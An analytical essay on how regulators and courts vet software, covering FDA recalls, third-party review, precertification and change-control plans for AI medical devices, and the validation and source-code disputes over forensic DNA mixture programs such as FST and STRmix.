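*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counts 162 recalls among 878 AI devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) process and sorts them by cause. Software design caused 68 of the recalls, or 42%, compared with 32% for software-related devices generally and 7% for all 510(k) devices. Changes of every kind, including those to software, suppliers and labels, caused only 11, or 7%.

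The recall categories can't separate defects that the FDA's reviewers missed at clearance from defects introduced later, which would have been the most useful thing to learn from them. The label "software design" doesn't identify the version in which a flaw first appeared, so a mistake introduced in version 4 could be listed under the same heading as one present since version 1. If the flaws were in the original designs, the reviewers could have found them at clearance, but that would be hard to reconcile with the agency's study of recalls in the 1990s, which traced almost 80% of software recalls to maintenance. The causes also come mainly from the makers' own investigations, and the makers were still investigating 37 of the 162 cases.

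The choice of predicate also seems to matter. Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used a text-extraction algorithm to identify the predicates of 35,176 devices of all kinds cleared by the FDA between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of these devices (11.4%) had been recalled.

Makers can cite a predicate that is under recall, and about 6% of the devices had at least one such predicate. Devices with three or more were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (2.8 to 15.8), which puts their risk at nearly double the average, but they made up only 0.8% of the sample, or some 280 devices. A new device may inherit a fault from its predicates, but some types of device probably have many recalls in every generation, which could also explain the link. The researchers call the study exploratory.

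### Recalls as evidence about the review

Devices that go through stricter FDA review are not recalled less often, so a recall does not necessarily mean that the FDA missed a fault it should have caught. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared premarket approval, the stricter route, with 510(k) clearance for the years 2008 to 2017. The 510(k) devices had 97% of all recall events, and Ren and colleagues cite the study to show that most recalls involve such devices. That share is to be expected, because nearly all devices take the 510(k) route. Devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to have a recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have one of the most serious kind. Within nine years, about 32% of the approved devices had a recall, compared with 12.6% of the cleared ones.

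Devices that need approval are riskier to begin with, and people presumably watch them more closely, so a higher recall rate among them would not mean that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. If recall rates can't show that the stricter review is better, they also can't show much about how good the lighter one is.

The same goes for the more comforting observation that AI devices have a lower recall rate than the 11.4% that Everhart and colleagues found for 510(k) devices as a whole. (*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (2026) gives the same rate for devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023.) AI devices are newer, so they have had less time to fail. Lee and colleagues' estimates imply that 8.2% of them are recalled within five years, which is not obviously better than 12.6% within nine years.

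Large companies are also more likely to learn of faults, since they have more devices in use, more customers to complain and a department to handle complaints. A start-up whose program misses a few tumors at three hospitals may never find out. Lee and colleagues counted the units that companies recalled but not the units in use, so their figures can't give a rate per unit. They also had to leave out faults that a company fixed in an ordinary update without calling it a recall. For these reasons, the finding about public companies is weak evidence that those companies make worse devices.

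The link between missing validation and recalls is harder to explain by differences in reporting. A company that runs a clinical study is probably also better at noticing faults later, so validated devices should have more recalls, but they have fewer. Hardware could still explain the link, because a company that adds an AI feature to a scanner may see no need for a clinical study.

Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective tests or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Dai suggested a five-year limit for such clearances. In 2023, the FDA issued draft guidance on choosing predicates and on when a 510(k) needs clinical data. Two years later, MedTech Dive reported that the guidance was still not final.

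### What the FDA turns away

The best evidence for the FDA's review would be a count of the faults it stopped before clearance, but the public figures cover only applications. Between 2003 and 2007 the agency reviewed 13,199 510(k) submissions for class I and II devices and cleared 90% of them, according to Government Accountability Office figures in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. It cleared 67% of the 342 class III devices submitted through the same route and approved 78% of original applications for premarket approval. The reviewers were apparently harder on riskier devices. But a 90% clearance rate could result from strict review of good applications or lax review of bad ones, and a refusal may mean only that the maker chose a poor predicate device for comparison.

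The FDA also won't start reviewing an incomplete submission. Its *Strengthening the 510(k) Program* describes a check for 52 elements, such as software documents and electrical safety data, and explains that passing it does not affect whether the agency will clear the device. Figures for premarket approval suggest that this check filters out few submissions. The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) reports that the agency turned back 21 applications and major supplements from fiscal 2023 to 2025 on the first attempt and later accepted 19 of them for review.

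The most useful work probably happens out of public view, after the FDA accepts a submission for review and before it decides, when a reviewer asks for more data and the maker reruns a test, rewrites a warning or fixes the program.

### Private reviewers

A small FDA program lets private firms do the first review of some devices. It began in 1996 as a voluntary scheme, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025), and Congress wrote it into law the following year. The maker of an eligible device sends its file to an accredited firm, which applies the FDA's criteria and sends the agency the file, a review and a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. Class III devices, permanent implants and devices that sustain life are not eligible. As with voting machines, the maker chooses and pays the private reviewer.

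For years the FDA redid much of the private reviewers' work. Hunt (2018), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Try Again*, a post on a law firm's blog about the FDA, called the third-party review program "less than effective" and thought the agency was conceding as much in a plan it had just published. That plan, *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews* (2018), explained that the law had until recently made some complex devices eligible and excluded some simple ones that would have suited the program. The private reviewers also lacked resources that FDA staff had, including an internal training course, experienced mentors and confidential databases of each device's history. The FDA promised training and templates but could not share the confidential data. It aimed for at least 85% of the private reviews to need no substantive re-review by late 2021.

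This diagnosis covers skill and information, but not whether review firms have a motive to be lenient because device makers pay them. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) has figures relevant to both issues. Between October 2022 and March 2026, 233 privately reviewed submissions reached an outcome.

| Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Private reviewer recommended clearance | 233 |
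| Private reviewer recommended refusal | 0 |
| FDA cleared the device | 203 |
| FDA refused | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 16 |
| Deleted or other | 5 |

The review process partly explains the perfect record of favorable recommendations, which makes the record less damning than it looks. The private review averaged between 74 and 102 days, depending on the year, including the time makers spent fixing deficiencies. A maker that expects a bad recommendation also has good reason to withdraw before its file reaches the FDA. The unanimous recommendations therefore don't show how many devices, if any, makers fixed or abandoned during the review.

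The FDA sent 64 requests for more information, about one for every four submissions, and 30 of the 233 submissions (13%) ended without clearance after a private reviewer had endorsed them. The 87% clearance rate is slightly below the 90% for ordinary submissions in 2003 to 2007, even though the privately reviewed devices are meant to be simpler and had already been through one review. The periods and the mix of devices differ, so the comparison is only rough, but it gives no sign that the private reviewers were filtering out weak submissions.

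In Ren and colleagues' study, 5.5% of the AI devices eligible for private review had a recall, against 4.1% of the others. These figures don't settle whether private review leads to more recalls, because eligible devices need not have gone to a private reviewer, and most 510(k) submissions don't go to one.

The FDA does police the reviewers. In its *Notice of Intent to Withdraw Accreditation* (March 2021), it told Accelerated Device Approval Services, a Miami firm, that the firm was substantially out of compliance with the law behind the program. The firm had misrepresented the identity and qualifications of its final reviewer, and the FDA withdrew its accreditation that August. The agency's final guidance of November 2024 covers conflicts of interest, quality and consistency. But two of the nine firms in the 2026 report handled 226 of the 233 submissions, so the FDA could hardly drop either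 without losing much of the program.

The FDA may have stopped repeating the reviews done by one of the two firms, Third Party Review Group. In the first half of fiscal 2026, its median review time for that firm's files was one day, and it cleared all ten that reached a decision. Ten files is a tiny sample, and the firm's reviews may have become good enough to trust. But if the FDA spends only a day on a file, it is much less likely to notice a poor private review.

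## The FDA's attempts to certify developers and approve updates in advance

Private reviewers took over some of the FDA's work, but they still examined one device at a time. In July 2017 the agency began the Software Precertification Pilot to test whether it could evaluate a company instead and then review that company's products less stringently. The pilot was a direct trial of vendor certification by a regulator, and it ended in 2022 without producing a permanent program. A more modest approach has lasted, in which the FDA can authorize a list of future updates when it reviews a device, and the maker may later release them without returning to the agency.

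### How a company would have earned lighter review

The FDA picked nine companies for the pilot from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade publication. They were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The pilot covered software that is a medical device in its own right, such as an app that looks for an irregular heartbeat. The agency thought rules dating from 1976 were a poor fit for such software, because its makers expect to keep changing it after release.

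A company had to show excellence in five areas: patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and "proactive culture". FDA staff judged this through an "excellence appraisal" covering 12 aspects of the company's work, from leadership and staffing to testing, subcontractors and maintenance. They talked to engineers, clinical staff, customer service and human resources, and reviewed the company's own data, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (updates it had to undo). The most mature companies could cite specific times they had used this data to improve a device.

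According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would have decided whether each new product from a precertified company needed review before sale. Any such review would have been streamlined. The company would then have used real-world data to show that the product remained safe and effective.

### The senators' objections

Three Democratic senators, Patty Murray, Elizabeth Warren and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA in October 2018 with more than two dozen questions. They worried that the agency meant to use data collected after a product's release to "reduce premarket review time or eliminate the need for premarket review", as MedTech Dive quoted them. They also asked which law allowed the FDA to precertify developers.

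The FDA planned to use De Novo, its route for new types of device. In its June 2019 reply to the senators, the agency called precertification critical for smart oversight of a rapidly changing field. The senators were not satisfied. MedTech Dive reported that in October 2019 they sent 18 more questions about the appraisals, the use of De Novo and the quality of the data that would come from products in use.

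The agency's one good answer was that no product skipped its ordinary review during the pilot. The senators were largely right on the legal question. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities".

### Testing the idea against ordinary reviews

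The FDA tested precertification in two ways. It took software submissions it had already reviewed and tried replacing some of the usual documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. It also reviewed new De Novo submissions from volunteers in the normal way and compared its decisions with those it would have reached from a "mock" package containing the appraisal and a streamlined review.

The one clear finding from the older files was that reviewers could work with either a bare statement that the company was precertified, if nobody expected them to check it, or a detailed report that they could examine in depth. Summaries of intermediate length were the worst option and "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Buyers who receive a two-page summary of a vendor's audit may have the same problem.

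The newer submissions produced much less. The FDA decided that De Novo was not the best way to run the test, and its final report gives no figure for how often the mock packages and the ordinary reviews led to the same decision. The pilot was meant to make that comparison. Without it, the pilot did not show whether lighter review would have let more bad products through.

### Legal obstacles and failures of measurement

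Some of the trouble was legal. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more parties, so the FDA limited the pilot to nine companies. Those nine had few products that were new enough for De Novo. Each De Novo decision also sets rules for every later device of the same type, so special rules that the FDA wrote for a precertified company's app would have applied to competitors that nobody had appraised. The FDA also couldn't make the nine companies provide anything beyond what the law already required, although they volunteered a good deal.

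Congress could remove all of those obstacles, and the FDA asked for new powers, but the measurement problems would have remained. The agency deliberately left its criteria open before the first appraisals so that it could learn what to look for, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted them into nine categories, but it struggled to reconcile what different companies reported, which made it hard to develop a method that others could repeat.

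Even a better appraisal would have had limits. The FDA could not yet identify any low-risk devices for which appraising the company would be enough by itself. For moderate-risk devices as a whole, it found that an appraisal could not replace checks of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity, which are probably the two things a hospital would most want a certificate to cover.

The FDA also assumed what the pilot most needed to test, stating as its first premise that the consistent and rigorous use of suitable processes results in safe and effective software. That may well be true, but the FDA could hardly test it with nine volunteers chosen from a large field. To learn how often an appraisal passes unsound companies, it would have had to include some in the pilot.

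The appraisals were still useful. The FDA learned more from figures showing how well a company's processes worked over time than from the written procedures alone, which matters when an auditor's main evidence is written policies. The agency also found that some of what makers submit describes the company and not the device, so it could in principle review that part once and reuse the result. It proposed that in future it would appraise companies and limit device reviews mainly to clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal can't reveal.

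### A past clearance as a credential

Soon afterwards, the FDA considered a cruder form of vendor certification. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for radiology, backed a petition to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the maker already held a clearance and met other conditions. The maker would also have decided for itself what monitoring the product needed after release. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, and the FDA denied it on April 1, 2026, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

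The agency answered that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient in" the processes behind even the cleared device, let alone the next one. It had some evidence for this from one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. Over several years, it had put on hold every submission for such software that it eventually cleared. The reasons always included deficiencies in the maker's performance testing or in the results, and many of these makers already had an authorization for similar software.

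*Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai's reply, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. The company argues that if every submission is put on hold, something may be wrong with the FDA's requirements. A 100% hold rate can't show whether that is true, just as a 90% clearance rate couldn't show how strict the FDA's reviews were. But it does count against the petition, because experienced makers evidently did not know how to satisfy the FDA at the first attempt. It is also rare public evidence of the fixes made between submission and clearance.

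### Approving the change before it happens

When the FDA refused the petition, it pointed makers to the predetermined change control plan. The agency had suggested such plans for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If a change follows a plan that the FDA has authorized, the maker needs neither a new 510(k) nor a supplement to a premarket approval. The FDA thus gained the legal authority for planned updates that it had lacked for precertification.

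The agency's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes a plan with three parts. The maker first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then gives a protocol for each one, covering the data it will use, how it will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and tell users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts.

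One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it on more images to catch more misplaced tubes. The FDA uses letters in place of percentages, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the cleared version flags 90% of misplaced tubes and leaves 85% of well-placed ones alone. The plan lets the maker release a retrained version if the 95% confidence intervals from a fresh test lie entirely above 90% for misplaced tubes flagged and 83% for well-placed tubes left alone.

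The maker tests the new version on 1,000 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with well-placed ones. The new version flags 930 of the misplaced tubes, or 93%, with an interval of about 91.4% to 94.6%, which passes. It correctly leaves 1,690 of the well-placed tubes unflagged, or 84.5%, with an interval of about 82.9% to 86.1%. The lower end is just under the required 83%, so the maker can't release this version under the plan, even though the measured drop is only half a point. With 4,000 well-placed tubes and the same 84.5%, the interval would have been about 83.4% to 85.6%, and the version would have passed.

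The maker can't avoid this by lowering the limit to 82%, because changing the plan will generally require a new submission. If a version passes, the maker updates the labeling, informs users, keeps the results in its own records and releases the update. The FDA doesn't check the results first. At the next submission, it expects a summary of the changes made under the plan, but it does not intend to review their adequacy again.

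If each update only had to come within two points of the version before it, five updates could make a model ten points worse without breaking the rule. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the maker must compare each retrained model with the original device, which prevents this. Section 515C has a similar safeguard for 510(k) devices. A maker that cites a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its own product with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, without any changes made under the plan.

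The arrangement depends on the maker following its own protocol. If the maker departs from an authorized plan, the device would generally be in violation of the law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. The agency can also refuse to authorize a plan in some cases if the maker's history shows quality-control failures that could seriously endanger health. The FDA therefore still considers the company's record, but only as a reason to refuse a plan.

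### Which changes a plan can cover

The FDA mentions three kinds of change that may be suitable for advance approval: better performance from retraining on the same kind of data, new sources of input or compatible equipment, and some changes in use, such as tuning the software for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. It recommends that makers list only a few specific changes, each of which they can test. It uses hypothetical cases to illustrate the limits.

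| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies | Claiming to predict an emergency before it begins |
| Skin lesion analyzer | Running on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version for patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with one condition, at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
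| Feeding tube checker | Catching more misplaced tubes, supporting more X-ray machines | Also looking for collapsed lungs |

In the feeding tube case, the maker retrains the program on the same database of images, and it detects collapsed lungs just as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. It still needs a new submission because, by law, a change under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. There is a good reason for this rule. A limit such as "at least 90%" is meaningful only when it is clear what the program is looking for, in which patients, and who will act on the answer. Missing a collapsed lung does a different kind of harm from missing a misplaced tube, so 90% might be fine for one and dangerous for the other.

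Changing the users of the skin lesion analyzer could also change its risks. The version for patients could have the same code and accuracy, but a patient who is falsely reassured may never see a doctor. The maker's risk assessment had assumed that a doctor would read the result.

A plan can also cover changes the software makes automatically as it learns, or changes that differ from one hospital to another. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an analysis of a proposal to bring the method into EU device law, describes a harder limit. It objects that the method covers only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate them.

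### Few plans and little evidence

Few AI devices have been authorized with a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a plan, according to Eglovitch's summary, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers are deterring makers. Use remained low in March 2026, when 2 of 24 newly cleared AI programs had a plan, according to *March 2026* (2026) by the consultancy Innolitics.

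Other counts don't agree. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* finds plans for 28 of 168 AI devices from 2024, or 16.7%, including 15 in radiology. But *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* finds only 34 radiology AI devices with plans through April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025, which leaves at most 12 for 2024. Poor records may partly explain the discrepancy, since the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for 9 of the 34. The share of AI devices with plans is probably closer to 5% than 17%, and it may be rising in radiology.

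It is still unknown whether the plans work. No published study appears to count the updates that makers have released under them, or to compare the safety of devices with and without a plan. Comparing recalls would not help much yet, because the 6.3% recall rate that Lee and colleagues found for AI devices would mean only about three recalls among the 43 devices.

At least one product, Fibresolve, has been updated under a plan that the FDA authorized with the original device. The software helps to diagnose a form of lung scarring. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the rules for the update. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data.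 These rules are sensible, but comparing subgroup performance with the previous version could let it slip over many updates. This one update shows that the method is workable, but it is little evidence of how often makers follow the rules.

Outsiders can't easily check the plans from their public descriptions. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, 72% of the plans had all four recommended elements in their public descriptions: the list of changes, the protocol, the risk assessment and a way of notifying users. Among those that described how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on the labeling or instructions, and only 33% put a notice in the software. The radiology study found no public summary that described continuous monitoring of performance, or the point at which a decline would trigger retraining.

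Doctors may not notice a decline in the software's performance either. The petition that the FDA refused in April claimed that radiologists would readily spot harmful changes in the software. The agency replied that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software has flagged a real cancer.

Generative AI strains the method further, because it is hard to fix an intended use for a program that will answer almost any question. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, not yet draft guidance, on devices that use generative AI. The risks it listed include uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use and limited visibility into other companies' foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. A maker whose product runs on another company's model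 may be unable to list the model's changes in advance, because it doesn't decide them. According to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the paper has 26 questions for the public, including some about files on foundation models and about a "competency-based approach" to review before sale.

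## Forensic software for DNA mixtures and breath alcohol

Crime laboratories in the United States don't need a federal agency's clearance before they use a new program on evidence. The developer tests the program, each laboratory tests it again, and a judge may decide whether a jury can hear the result. Defendants have the strongest motive to find faults in the software, but courts have usually refused to let defense experts examine its source code.

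### How the software weighs a DNA mixture

A crime scene sample often contains DNA from several people, for instance when three or four have handled the same gun. Laboratories compare DNA at places called loci, where people commonly differ. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at each locus. In a mixture, the analyst sees alleles from several people together and may be unable to tell which came from the same person. If there is very little DNA, some alleles fail to show up, which is called drop-out, and stray ones can appear.

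Probabilistic genotyping software analyzes a DNA mixture by calculating how probable the observed alleles would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample, and how probable they would be if an unknown person had contributed instead. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

Suppose a sample contains DNA from the victim and one other person. At the first locus the victim has alleles 12 and 14, and the sample shows 12, 14, 16 and 17. The suspect has 16 and 17, so this result is close to certain if the suspect contributed. If 10% of alleles in the population are 16s and 20% are 17s, the chance that an unknown person has one of each is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio at this locus is 1 / 0.04 = 25.

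At the second locus, one of the suspect's alleles is missing. Drop-out could explain this, but suppose the program puts the probability of the result at 0.04 if the suspect contributed and 0.10 if someone else did. The ratio is then 0.4, which favors the suspect. If a third locus gives 8, the program multiplies the three:

25 × 0.4 × 8 = 80

A likelihood ratio of 80 means that the DNA result is 80 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they didn't, not that the suspect is 80 times more likely to be guilty. If the other evidence put the odds that the suspect had contributed at 1 to 1,000, the DNA raises them to 80 to 1,000, a probability of about 7%. New York City's laboratory described ratios above 1 by how strongly they supported the suspect having contributed: "limited" support from 1 to 10, "moderate" from 10 to 100, "strong" from 100 to 1,000, and "very strong" above that.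 A ratio below 1 counts against the suspect having contributed.

Before running the program, analysts must estimate how many people contributed DNA. That estimate and the choice of program can both change the result considerably. *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree* (Matthews, Northup and colleagues, 2020) describes a fingernail sample that was analyzed with two leading programs after a conviction. Both results pointed away from the defendant, but TrueAllele's was in the trillions, while STRmix's was 666, which the laboratory considered uninformative.

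There is generally no agreed correct likelihood ratio to settle such disagreements, even for a mixture that a laboratory made itself. A tester can check whether a program includes the people who contributed DNA and excludes those who did not, but usually cannot check whether a reported ratio of 80 should have been 200.

### Who approves the software

| Step | What it covers | Who reads the source code |
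|---|---|---|
| Developer's validation | Performance on many kinds of sample | The maker's own programmers |
| Laboratory's validation | The program with that laboratory's equipment and staff | Normally nobody |
| Laboratory accreditation | Whether the laboratory follows required procedures | Normally nobody |
| State commission, in New York | New methods and the data supporting them | Nobody, in the case described below |
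| Court hearing | Whether the method is reliable or generally accepted | Defense experts, if the judge allows it |

Judges have seldom let defendants examine the source code. Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, who develop STRmix, noted in *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) that the court decisions listed by a competitor overwhelmingly denied access. An exception was a 2021 appeal in New Jersey. According to Ankney's *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code*, that ruling gives defendants access to the code of novel software if they show a particular need.

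The laboratory's own validation is supposed to find the limits within which its results are reliable, such as limits on the number of contributors and the amount of DNA. Federal judges have excluded results from samples that fell outside these limits. But *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) found that a laboratory can satisfy the American validation standard, ASB 018, without setting any such limits. All five of the public validation reports it examined could count as compliant, yet none restricted the software's use because of failures in testing. Laboratories can follow the standard's instructions to "address" or "consider" various matters with little or no testing. At least one federal court has nevertheless counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting the evidence.

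Five reports is a small sample. Two of the researchers, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, have testified for defendants, but anyone can check whether a report states a limit.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's DNA laboratory, began developing its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2009. The state's review of FST was substantive. According to *People v Burrus* (Chun, 2023), a judge's ruling on whether a jury could hear FST results, a subcommittee of DNA scientists heard several presentations. In May 2010 it asked for more work on whether drop-out at one locus was independent of drop-out at another. It recommended approval that October, and the New York State Commission on Forensic Science approved FST in December.

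The laboratory put FST into use in April 2011. A day later it learned of a case with a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. A programmer making unrelated changes, some of them cosmetic, had accidentally deleted a couple of words from a line of code. The laboratory restored the line and, to prevent further negative ratios, added a routine that sums the frequencies of the alleles seen at each locus. If the sum is 97% or more in any of four population groups, FST leaves that locus out.

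Leaving out a locus is the same as giving it a ratio of 1. In the example above, leaving out the second locus would raise the result from 80 to 200 and the label from "moderate" to "strong". Leaving out the third would lower the result to 10. FST gave the analyst no notice when it left out a locus. The laboratory re-ran some validation samples and tested the new version against 1,246 people who had not contributed DNA to them, but it did not report the change to the commission. An assistant director, Eugene Lien, later said that the change "did not affect the methodology of the program".

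*The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, by Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, reports that the laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. For years the laboratory refused to let defense experts read the code or even run the program. A federal judge ordered the laboratory to hand over the code in 2016. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* credits Adams with the first review.

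Adams and his colleagues ran some of the laboratory's validation samples on their own copy. For one sample, taken from a pen, they got a different ratio from the one in the validation study. They traced the difference to the routine, which had left out three loci with ratios of 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. The product of these ratios is about 2.2, so leaving them out cut this sample's overall ratio by more than half, in a defendant's favor. The judge later unsealed the code, and the news organization ProPublica published it.

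### The re-test on known mixtures

Matthews and colleagues, whose team included Adams and staff of the Legal Aid Society, then ran FST with and without the routine, using the 439 two- and three-person mixtures from the laboratory's validation study. The routine left out at least one locus in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7%.

The team made 1,245 comparisons with actual contributors. The label changed in 36 of these, or 2.9%. Three contributors went from included to excluded, and one went from excluded to included.

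The team also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. The table shows the number in which FST wrongly favored including the person.

| Support for including a non-contributor | Routine off | Routine on |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 18 | 14 |
| Moderate | 4 | 7 |
| Strong | 0 | 1 |
| Very strong | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 23 |

Switching the routine on cleared five of the 23 and implicated five others, four of whom FST had excluded, so the total did not change. Among real contributors, the label moved toward exclusion for 24 and toward inclusion for 12. Among non-contributors, it moved toward exclusion for 73 and toward inclusion for 43.

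These figures don't support the suspicion that the laboratory had rigged FST for prosecutors, and the researchers found no evidence that it had tried to. But the average effect doesn't help a defendant who was one of the 43. A routine that affected nearly a quarter of the validation mixtures also seems too significant to have gone unreported.

The Legal Aid Society and the Federal Defenders complained to the state in 2017. The complaint eventually went to the subcommittee that had recommended FST. Most of the subcommittee's members had changed since the recommendation, and it found no merit in the complaint.

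Courts have disagreed about FST. In 2022, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in *State v. Rochat* that scientists did not generally accept FST as reliable, since only one laboratory had used it and the subcommittee's approval was not enough. Chun reached the opposite conclusion a year later, in a case about a 1980 murder. FST had given a ratio of 476 million for DNA from under the victim's fingernail. The sample contained 19 picograms of DNA, but the laboratory had measured drop-out in mixtures only down to 25 picograms. The judge thought the defense could raise such objections before the jury.

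The judge disagreed with New Jersey partly because the laboratory had described FST in peer-reviewed journals. But the original article left out the 97% routine, so its reviewers could not object to it.

### STRmix and its published errors

New York City has since moved to STRmix, which government laboratories in New Zealand and South Australia developed. One hundred American laboratories now use it, and it has produced results in more than 700,000 cases worldwide, according to STRmix's *Software Has Proven Highly Effective in Resolving Complex Mixed DNA Profiles*.

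STRmix's makers are much more open about mistakes than New York's laboratory was. Their website lists fifteen coding faults that affected likelihood ratios, with the versions involved and usually the size of the effect. In early versions, for example, every calculation started between midnight and 1 a.m. used the same random seed. Most of the faults had small effects, and several changed the ratio by less than a factor of ten. A change of that size hardly matters to a ratio in the billions, but it could move a weak result from one verbal label to the next.

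Staff at Queensland Health in Australia found the best-known fault in December 2014, when they noticed that STRmix gave slightly different ratios for the same person in an ordinary run and in a database search. The fault was more likely to occur when analysts overestimated the number of contributors, and the developers had mistakenly told users that overestimating was safer. They released a corrected version within two weeks. Queensland issued new statements with minor changes to the ratio in 23 cases. In 37 other cases the reported ratio stayed the same, partly because Australian laboratories cap reported ratios at 100 billion. The developers know of no case in which the fault wrongly included someone.

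### Testing against code review

Buckleton and colleagues recorded how each of the 14 faults known in STRmix in 2022 had been found. Users or the developers noticed three because a result looked wrong. The developers found another eight by repeating the program's intermediate calculations separately and getting a different answer, and a single user found the remaining three the same way. That user was apparently Steven Myers, a criminologist who reproduced every step of STRmix's calculations in Excel. Nobody found any of the 14 by reviewing the code or through a court case.

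The developers conclude that code review alone is a poor way to find errors but becomes useful once a strange result has shown where to look. Their most persuasive example is EuroForMix, whose code anyone can read. For one real contributor to a four-person mixture, STRmix gave a ratio of about 60 billion billion in favor of inclusion, while EuroForMix gave about 1/56, which pointed to exclusion. The STRmix team could tell from the alleles that EuroForMix was wrong, but they struggled to see the mistake in the code even after EuroForMix's developer had directed them to the right section. Correcting it changed the ratio more than a thousandfold for 9 of 52 real contributors.

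This is good evidence that testing works, but much weaker evidence that code review doesn't. Very few outsiders have been able to review STRmix's code, and those who did worked under restrictions, so it is not surprising that they have found none of the 14 faults. The developers also concede that a code review could have found FST's routine. Adams's team needed both methods, because the odd result on the pen led them to examine the code, which then explained the result. They could use neither method until the court gave them access.

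Testing a program on known samples can miss errors that only repeating its calculations will reveal. If the program reports a likelihood ratio of one million for a real contributor when its own equations give ten million, it still passes the test because it included the right person. Repeating the calculations revealed eleven of the fourteen faults.

Defense lawyers and their experts have asked for independent testing of forensic software. In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, filed in a New Jersey murder case, Lerer (2025) argues that independent testers should both verify and validate software when errors can deprive people of their liberty. Verification checks that the software does what its specification requires, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. On this view, tests on known samples and a defense expert's limited look at the code can't replace independent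 verification and validation.

The defense relied on an engineering standard, IEEE 1012, which for the most critical systems requires testers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's creators, testified that the standard was voluntary, that separate teams wrote and tested the program, and that the government set their salaries. But he testified that the South Australian agency receives 10% of license sales, about $1 million a year, which implies total sales of roughly $10 million. The institutions therefore have a financial interest even if their employees' pay does not depend on sales.

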